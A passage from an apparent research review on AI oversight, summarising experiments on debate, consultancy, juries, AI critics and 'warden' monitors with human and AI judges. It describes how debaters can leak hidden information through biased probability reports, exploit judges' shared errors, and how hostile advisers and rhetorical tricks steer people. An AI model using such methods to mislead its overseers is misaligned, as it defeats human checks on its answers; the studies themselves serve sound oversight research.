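Suppose the organiser gets 1% of checks wrong and the AI system always answers adequately, so c = 0.99 and a = 1. The limit q̄ rises only from 0.9 to 0.901, and 29 checks are still enough. But if every mistake makes a sound requirement look violated, a correct schedule survives 29 checks with probability 0.99²⁹, or about 75%, so the organiser would reject about one correct schedule in four. To reject only one in 20, they could make at most about one mistake in 570 checks. Theorem 2 gives these survival rates as minimums, since some mistakes may do no harm.

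For such a short list, checking each of the ten requirements once works better than drawing them at random. An organiser with the same error rate would then accept the faulty schedule at most 1% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues analyse a schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, and assume that the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly. Reaching the 5% target then takes 332 passed checks. If the organiser draws only a fifth of the questions at random and uses the rest to follow up on suspicious entries, it takes 1,663 passed checks, because only the random ones count in the theory. If each of the organiser's mistakes counts against the schedule, a correct schedule has almost no chance of passing either review. As with obfuscated arguments, random checks are a poor way to find a single fault.

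### When several small checks beat one large check

Random checks are much stronger when each has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the answer. Freivalds' test, for example, checks the product of two matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. To test whether A times B equals C, the checker draws a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C contains any error, the results differ at least half the time, however large the matrices are.

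Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with multiplying the two tables directly, using the same total effort. Direct multiplication would expose any error if the person did it perfectly, but the chance of accepting a wrong product can be as high as the person's chance of making a mistake. They put that chance at 6.2%, above their 5% target. The five tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time, which meets both the 5% target and a 10% limit on rejecting correct products. With four tests, the person would accept too many wrong products, and with six, the theory no longer guarantees that enough correct ones pass.

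In general, n small checks meet both targets if the person performs each one correctly with probability at least

τ = max{ (1 − δ^(1/n))/(1 − q), (1 − γ)^(1/n)/a }.

The first expression ensures that the checks catch enough false claims, and the second that enough true claims are accepted. The small checks beat the large one when they reach this level and the large check misses at least one target. In the matrix example, τ is 98.9%, while the single multiplication would need to be only 95% reliable. Each small check must therefore be more reliable than the large one with only a fifth of the effort, so splitting helps only if it makes each check much easier.

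Zhang and colleagues assign each check a cognitive load, meaning how much a person must read and keep in mind, and assume that reliability falls exponentially as the load rises. If they halve the load of the direct multiplication, it also meets both targets. Greater expertise can also remove the advantage of small checks.

The paper's simulations used only AI models. One model defended an answer, and another could accept, reject or challenge it, without following the prescribed checks or acceptance threshold. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, 93.5% of the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, and this rose to 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and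 that it should keep up a convincing defence.

Haiku did worse on 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 25.0% of the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging GPT-5.5 on the same questions, accepted 36.9% of the wrong answers and 73.5% of the right ones. These results suggest that acceptance by a weak judge can stop being informative when questions get harder, but they don't estimate c for people.

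### Honest arguments with a second purpose

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a belief that the debate did not test. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe is right, but selects true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The debate rules test only the claim about safety and leave the debater free to choose which true facts to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

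This concern about framing motivates the paper, but its theorems address the narrower question of how much a debater can reveal about a hidden fact without hurting its chance of winning. Holland and colleagues study the version of doubly-efficient debate in which human answers are random. The debate's rules tolerate small errors in the probabilities Alice reports, so she can shift every report slightly upwards if neglect caused the damage and slightly downwards if it did not.

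Shifts smaller than 1/(16d) provably change Alice's chance of winning by less than 1.4 percentage points, where d is 150K rounded up and K is the same measure of sensitivity as in the original protocol. The information the transcript reveals grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until little is left to reveal. With K = 1, the shift must stay below 1/2,400, so a clear signal takes roughly six million steps, and the leak is a concern mainly for very long computations.

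A partial remedy is to let Bob also object when the average of Alice's recent reports is too high or too low. This catches constant shifts of at least 1/(d√W) over a window of W steps. Alice wins at most one debate in 150 with such a shift, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The guarantee covers none of the shifts that were safe for Alice under the old rules unless the window is longer than 256 steps, and longer windows give the judge more to audit. The proof covers only this way of leaking information.

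These theorems measure what the transcript reveals, whether or not the judge notices it or interprets it correctly. None of them shows that a debater can make the judge believe a chosen conclusion. A footnote defines a score for how close the judge's belief comes to one the debater has chosen, but no theorem uses it. A theory of framing would need a model of how people's beliefs change depending on which true facts they are shown and in what order. Presentation can also affect the verdict itself. In an experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetorical techniques moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, although the evidence in the underlying story was the same.

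### Systematic errors and juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, which they call *judge hacking*, and that varied juries might reduce the risk. They stress the worst case among all the claims a debater could steer the debate towards. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument.

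A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to that worst case. Suppose a judge would answer 999 of 1,000 possible final questions correctly and always gets the same one wrong. The judge would do extremely well on a random test, but a debater who can lead the argument to that one question wins with a false claim every time. Repeating the debate does not help, because the judge makes the same mistake again. If the judge's mistakes were random, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict would remove most of them.

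A jury can correct a juror's error only if enough of the others do not share it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for this. In the formula, the share of jurors who would answer correctly varies from question to question, and it varies more when the jurors' errors are more strongly correlated. The table applies the formula to jurors who are right 70% of the time on average, and adds a case in which each juror is right only 40% of the time.

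| Jurors | Majority right: 70% jurors, independent errors | Majority right: 70% jurors, error correlation 0.5 | Majority right: 40% jurors, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 71% | 35% |
| 7 | 87% | 72% | 29% |

With a correlation of 0.5, six extra jurors add only about two percentage points. *SLMJury* (2026) uses a related formula in which the variance of the panel's error is proportional to (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K, where K here is the number of jurors and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.5, no panel, however large, has a lower variance than two independent jurors would.

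The last column is the most worrying for debate. A dishonest debater would look for claims that mislead most people, and on such claims a larger jury is more likely to be wrong, even if jurors make errors independently. A more varied jury could help if it makes such claims harder to find. Misleading engineers, lawyers and nurses with different blind spots is harder than exploiting one bias that all the jurors share.

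Simply mixing jurors may not provide this variety. In *When the Judge Changes*, the errors of AI models from different families were not independent when all the models received the same prompt. Carro and colleagues list further open questions from Voudouris, Witte and Akata, including whether jurors should deliberate, how much weight to give their confidence, and whether to combine people with AI systems.

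### Numbers that only experiments can supply

In the human-checker model, the structure of the task can sometimes give the limit q, as it does for random requirements or Freivalds' test. The other two limits, a and c, need evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that an organiser makes no more than one mistake in 570 checks would take roughly 1,700 checks in a row without a mistake.

Even that record would establish only an average success rate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an average over people, rounds or tasks does not establish the limit c that Theorem 1 needs. That limit must hold at every point in the review and against every strategy the AI system might use, including giving accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. They propose an experiment in which three groups review the same claims with equal resources. One group would check the whole claim at once, another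 would check details using a fixed set of evidence, and the third would check details and request evidence from the AI system. Comparing the groups would show whether splitting the work helps and whether the dialogue adds anything. The experiment would also provide data on how reliability changes with effort, expertise and fatigue. The present model uses invented values for these effects.

The argument for juries depends on how often jurors make the same mistake about claims that a capable debater chose to mislead them. Jurors' errors could be much less correlated on ordinary test questions, so an experiment would need debaters who search for the jury's shared mistakes.

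## People judging alone or with one AI adviser

The theory depends on how often people get their checks right, and the simplest evidence comes from giving them hard questions without an AI adviser. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a test of 448 four-choice questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Highly skilled people from other fields averaged over 30 minutes per question with free use of the web and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing would have given 25%, and specialists in the question's own field got 65%.

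One of GPQA's creators writes in a post on an NYU website that the non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers, so they had good reason to try hard. The post also shows that 65% understates what the specialists knew, because that figure covers every question the team collected, including faulty ones. In a quarter of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the question's writer, the specialist later described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

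When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. By October 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called the test "clearly saturated". A non-expert who asks a current model such a question will nearly always get the right answer, but has little independent way to recognise a wrong one. GPQA did not directly measure how well non-experts recognise an AI system's errors, because nobody showed them its reasoning and asked them to find the error.

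### Talking to an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* and split them between two tasks. Five answered questions from MMLU, a collection based largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other five had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it. They answered 100 questions with an AI assistant, which they could question however they liked, and then 100 without it.

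| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants worked out ways to test the assistant. They asked for single facts before asking for the answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

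These averages come from eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out the two groups' best performers, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided, because sandwiching requires judges who know less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible in real oversight, although accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points from the first half of the assisted work to the second. The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined verdict had the maximum confidence of 99%, but it was right 81% of the time.

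### Why deference is the standard to beat

A person and an AI system can do better together than either does alone, even if the person never evaluates the system's answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the other 60, which gives 55 correct answers on average. An assistant is right 65% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the assistant on the other 60, they get 79 right on average. These invented scores of 55, 65 and 79 follow a pattern close to the 57%, 66% and 75% in the exam experiment.

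Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and found suggestive evidence that participants may have done best when they either knew the answer or took the assistant's first reply. On the exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. However, hard questions could also have led to longer conversations. On the story questions, the number of messages made no difference.

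If this explanation is right, part of the gain came from people knowing things the model did not, and that part will shrink as models come to know more. A method of oversight should therefore have to do better than a person who accepts every answer. In open consultancy, such a person is right as often as the AI system.

This standard gets harder to meet as the system improves. Suppose a system is right on 96 of 100 two-choice questions. A judge who spots all four errors but also rejects five correct answers ends up with 95 right, one fewer than a judge who accepts everything. Yet accepting everything catches no errors, so it is not oversight, and it gives right and wrong answers the same rating, so it is useless for training.

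Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that people would know little about. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Alone, they got 55% right. They then questioned a chatbot, having read that it was right most of the time but not always. Its direct answers were right on three of each person's four questions. The chatbot helped participants considerably, raising their score to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers.

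Half of the participants also saw arguments that the chatbot had written for both possible answers. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned test found no reliable benefit. In an exploratory analysis, people who had seen both arguments did better when the chatbot was wrong. However, a planned test of whether the arguments helped people distinguish the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones found no effect. Participants who saw both arguments moved less towards the chatbot's answer in general, so the arguments may have made them more sceptical of the chatbot without making them better at judging when it was right.

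The chatbot's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants still answered correctly in 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In six, the participant learned nothing useful from the chat, and in another six the participant was right for unrelated reasons, such as mixing up the two options. In the other 40, about a fifth of the 192, the participant caught the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a system that is competently deceptive or whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

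### Research after seeing the answer

Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on a question and could not consult outside sources. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. They gave a first impression, read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. The freelancers averaged 74% correct, while GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

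About half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. This group averaged 73%. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the result is weak evidence about what better guidance could do.

After the research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. This was true even of the 39 participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An answer with a wrong conclusion can contain many true statements, and a reader who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too.

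Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The scores of those who had seen the answers clustered much more closely around 75%, the score a person would get by accepting every answer. This pattern is what one would expect if the answers held good researchers back, but ten people are too few to establish that they did.

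Both studies used OpenAI models from 2023. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy by a modern frontier model.

Their results fit a wider pattern found by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse in decision tasks and better in tasks that involved creating content. When people were better than the AI system, working together usually improved on both, but when the AI system was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

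### Giving people the cases where they do better

An AI system that is better than people overall may still be worse at some identifiable part of the work. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini had given to real users, and used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers on each sentence as the ground truth.

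The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as their AI rater. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among them were right 80.6% of the time.

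Jain and colleagues then accepted the AI rater's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority vote otherwise. On the 280 sentences sent to people, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%, a gain of about 30 sentences. This raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The method depends on the AI rater having low confidence where it makes mistakes, because people would never see its high-confidence errors.

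### Evidence without a verdict

The AI rater's work might still help people with those 280 sentences, even though its verdicts were less accurate than theirs. Jain and colleagues showed nine groups of raters different parts of its output. A tenth group, which saw none of it, was right 67.3% of the time. The only help that reliably improved on this was the search results and selected quotations without the AI rater's reasoning or verdict. Raters given that help were right 73.3% of the time.

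Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% on sentences where the AI rater was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. Where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, and overall they gained no reliable advantage. Verdicts with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Raters who saw only quotations improved to 79.3% where the AI rater was right and did no worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong.

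One likely reason is that a verdict with an explanation gives people a conclusion and an argument to accept, while quotations leave them to reach the conclusion themselves. A quotation can also be accurate and relevant even when the AI system has misread what it implies. This mattered on the routed sentences, where about four in ten verdicts were wrong. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor on-screen warnings that the information could mislead prevented over-reliance.

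In a follow-up with more raters per sentence, majority votes by people who saw the quotations were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using these votes brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with the AI rater's 87.7%. This shows that people can improve the accuracy of a system that outperforms them, at least when the system identifies the cases where human help is needed.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the routed sentences, and showing verdicts and confidence scores now lowered accuracy. By then, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the whole set. Practised raters could presumably find good evidence themselves, and when they followed a wrong verdict, they were more likely to be giving up a correct judgment.

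Practice probably explains some of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The lower figure uses votes from the first round, while the follow-up was open to people who had already taken part. By the later round, routing with unassisted votes reached 90.3%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may make routing look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

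### Critics that point to a flaw

An AI critic gives the judge a specific objection to check, such as the bug pointed out in Leike's example. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. One summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game. Anyone who has the story can confirm this quickly.

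People who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that people had written to be misleading, readers who saw critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, although their summaries were also harder to criticise.

Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell that an answer was flawed with its ability to explain the flaw. Explanation lagged behind detection, and they found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew. The written objections a judge receives from a critic model may therefore omit problems the model can detect, which limits any method that depends on those objections.

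*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, on programs written by ChatGPT. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described them, and other contractors then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their specialised knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

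One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with that name, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A folder called "safedir2", for example, begins with the same letters. Many programmers who would have missed this can see it at once when shown.

Critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments could delete the bad ones and add their own. The resulting reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone. Compared with accepting CriticGPT's reviews unchanged, they contained fewer invented bugs but caught only about as many real ones.

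These experiments measured the quality of written reviews, as rated by contractors who could read a description of the known bug. The experiments do not show how often a reviewer with a critic would correctly accept or reject a whole program. The reviewers also had the skills to understand most of the objections, unlike the judges Wentworth worries about.

### Warnings about a hostile adviser

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) studied advisers with a hidden goal, whereas the advisers in Recchia and colleagues' and Jain and colleagues' main experiments made honest mistakes. In the study, 120 people each made four decisions after talking to an AI system: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present, and whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the system tried to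 steer the person towards a bad choice, such as a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

People with only the hostile adviser made the choice it was steering them toward 65.4% of the time. Other participants also had a *warden*, a second AI system that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. These participants made that choice 30.4% of the time. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash, so spotting manipulation in a conversation apparently took less ability than carrying it out. The warden's effect was smallest in the hiring task, where it was not statistically significant.

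The warnings also made people distrust honest advisers. When the adviser had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the 35-point reduction in successful manipulation outweighs that loss only when more than about one adviser in five is hostile. Where manipulation is rare, a warden would have to raise fewer false alarms to be worth using, unless manipulation does much more harm than excessive caution.

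This experiment tested resistance to persuasion more than the ability to judge answers beyond one's competence, because participants could see the candidates' profiles or the funds' payoffs and could have compared the options themselves. Some of the lost trust was also fairly harmless. In the file-access task, people with a warden usually offered an honest assistant narrower access, such as uploading the particular files it needed, rather than refusing outright.

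## People judging debates between AI systems

The wardens in the last experiment could warn a person about an adviser but, unlike debaters, had no rival answer to defend. The earliest tests of debate with human judges used people as debaters, in place of AI systems that might one day argue as well as people.

### Arguments about a text the judge can search

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the correct answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could also search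 the story in that time.

The excerpts improved judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best decoy. On these questions, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and excerpts, and 71.7% with the story, excerpts and arguments. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. Longer arguments were slightly more persuasive, with ten extra words making judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer the argument supported.

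Neither argument in this experiment replied to the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added written counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgment. These judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% with the counter-arguments too. The differences were not statistically significant. The arguments still made no measurable difference under a new payment rule that made it worth abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure.

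In both experiments, the judges could look things up and had already been given relevant excerpts. The arguments could therefore add little except interpretations, half of which supported a wrong answer.

### Arguments about a text the judge cannot see

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judge saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and chose when to end the debate.

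In 154 debates between people, judges picked the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in 96 human consultancies. Because some questions were ambiguous or faulty, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

The opponent helped mainly by bringing out evidence. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater has an incentive to supply that evidence. Debates were also shorter than consultancies (2.7 rounds against 4.0) and revealed less of the story, probably because judges could give some credit to a claim that the opponent had left unchallenged. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either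 side could answer the other.

The same experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters showed no benefit from debate. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges as a consultant. They found the correct answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues inferred from this that more skilled debaters make debate work better and consultancy work worse. The evidence for this is thin because the AI results did not differ significantly from the human ones. The researchers also added the consultancies only in June 2023, four months into the study, and the group of participants changed over that time.

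The judges look better when measured by accuracy alone than by the probabilities they stated. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Someone who stated 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges beat that score on average only in debates between people, where they averaged −0.89. In the other three conditions, they averaged between −1.16 and −1.24.

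A few months later, AI debaters improved judges' accuracy, as human debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most likely to persuade the judge. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. People who can read the stories score about 89% or more on such questions. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best, so the results apply to careful judges.

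Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 AI debaters of varying skill. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the greater its advantage when it argued for the correct answer, and debates between two copies of a persuasive debater led to more accurate verdicts. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts, because selecting for persuasiveness helped the dishonest ones more. This is the most direct evidence for the hope that debate improves as AI systems do, but the judges were AI models, so it does not establish the same trend for people.

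### Why a hidden text is a weak stand-in for better reasoning

In these experiments, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to a document. They could show the judge parts of it by quoting, and neither side could dispute that the quoted words were there. An AI system whose advantage is better reasoning may have no such document to quote. Software can't mark a step of reasoning as genuine the way it marks a quotation, so the judge has to follow the step. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to gaps between debaters and judges in reasoning or persuasive skill.

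The stories also contained clear answers to the questions. The researchers used only questions on which every reader who had no time pressure had chosen the same answer, so an honest debater could usually find a decisive passage. Judges rarely began with a strong opinion. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge started within five percentage points of even odds. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information a judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

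### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a topic people already had beliefs about. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged whether claims were true, such as one comparing homemade cloth masks with surgical ones. GPT-4o argued in the debates and had access to relevant sources. Fact-checkers had compared the claims with scientific articles.

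Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. Across 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a consultant contradicted the judge's initial answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if that answer was wrong and 51% of the time if it was right. Judges started out right more often than wrong, so consultants contradicted correct judges more often than mistaken ones, and the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

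Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The difference was smaller for sceptics partly because consultancy made them slightly more accurate, while it made mainstream judges less accurate.

Debate also made the judges' confidence ratings more accurate, though they remained poor. Their Brier score, a measure of squared error where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always stated 50% would score 0.25.

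### Science questions without a hidden text

In their October 2026 study of 507 people, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no private document. Each participant judged only one session, so they could not apply lessons from one debate to the next, and they were told not to look anything up.

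One question was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and the opponent replied that a country cannot ban something that does not functionally exist. The dishonest debater had to argue this because the experiment required each debater to stay consistent with a general position, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Someone who remembers Concorde can reject that position without following the argument, so the rule may have made some lies easier to catch.

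The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts at each stage.

| Protocol | Verdicts | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
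| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

After correction for multiple tests, only the gains from the plain debate and the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. In the plain debate, 19 people moved from the wrong statement to the right one and four moved the other way. Random changes of mind would also have raised the score, because more people started out wrong than right. But only 13 or 14 of 23 random changes would have been corrections, so the debates did push people towards the truth.

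The judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is still poor. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the score is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Even if the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 115 such judges to be right 95% of the time. People who began with the wrong general position improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but still ended below chance.

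Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less certain than it appears from the before-and-after figures. The consultancy group started ten points higher, and the gap between the two final scores is small enough to be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in confidence. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

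Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. After the debate about the 1970s, for instance, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges got 58.4% of these related questions right, which was not significantly above chance. Their accuracy on the debated questions was similar, at 57.6%, but the uncertainty about the difference spans roughly 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the benefit transfers.

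### Votes and discussions

The voting results are relevant to the argument that juries could protect debate from the errors of single judges. The researchers took people who had separately judged the same debate, grouped them into juries of three afterwards, and decided each jury's verdict either by simple majority or by weighting each vote by the person's confidence.

Most of the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% came from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the jurors, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate, so voting added roughly four to seven points. Three jurors who are each right 59% of the time and make independent errors would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% for simple voting. Weighting votes by confidence produced a net gain of only two correct groups out of 72. The debaters argued for assigned statements and could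 not search for claims that would mislead a whole jury, so the results do not cover the case that matters most for the theory, in which debaters can do so.

Judges discussed the debate in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with two AI models, each assigned to one of the statements, produced a small gain that was not significant.

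### Rhetoric in detective stories

Liu and colleagues published their experiment on rhetoric in the same month. Two AI debaters read a detective story, and one accused the guilty suspect while the other accused an innocent one. Each of the 369 participants read one debate but not the story, then chose a culprit. In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques: building its case around its own opening facts, reasoning fallaciously, using technical jargon, or padding its argument with extra detail.

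When the first speaker used a manipulation technique, 66.9% of judges sided with that speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The 8.6-point shift towards the speaker using the technique is half of that gap. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but only about 75 people saw each technique, and no single estimate was statistically significant. In debates without manipulation, 70.8% sided with the first speaker, so the techniques appeared to help only the second speaker. That comparison is based on 72 people and could be due to chance.

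Two design choices probably enlarged the effect. Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or object to jargon. But a debater trained to win could search for effective rhetoric much more thoroughly than this filter did, and could adapt it to the individual judge.

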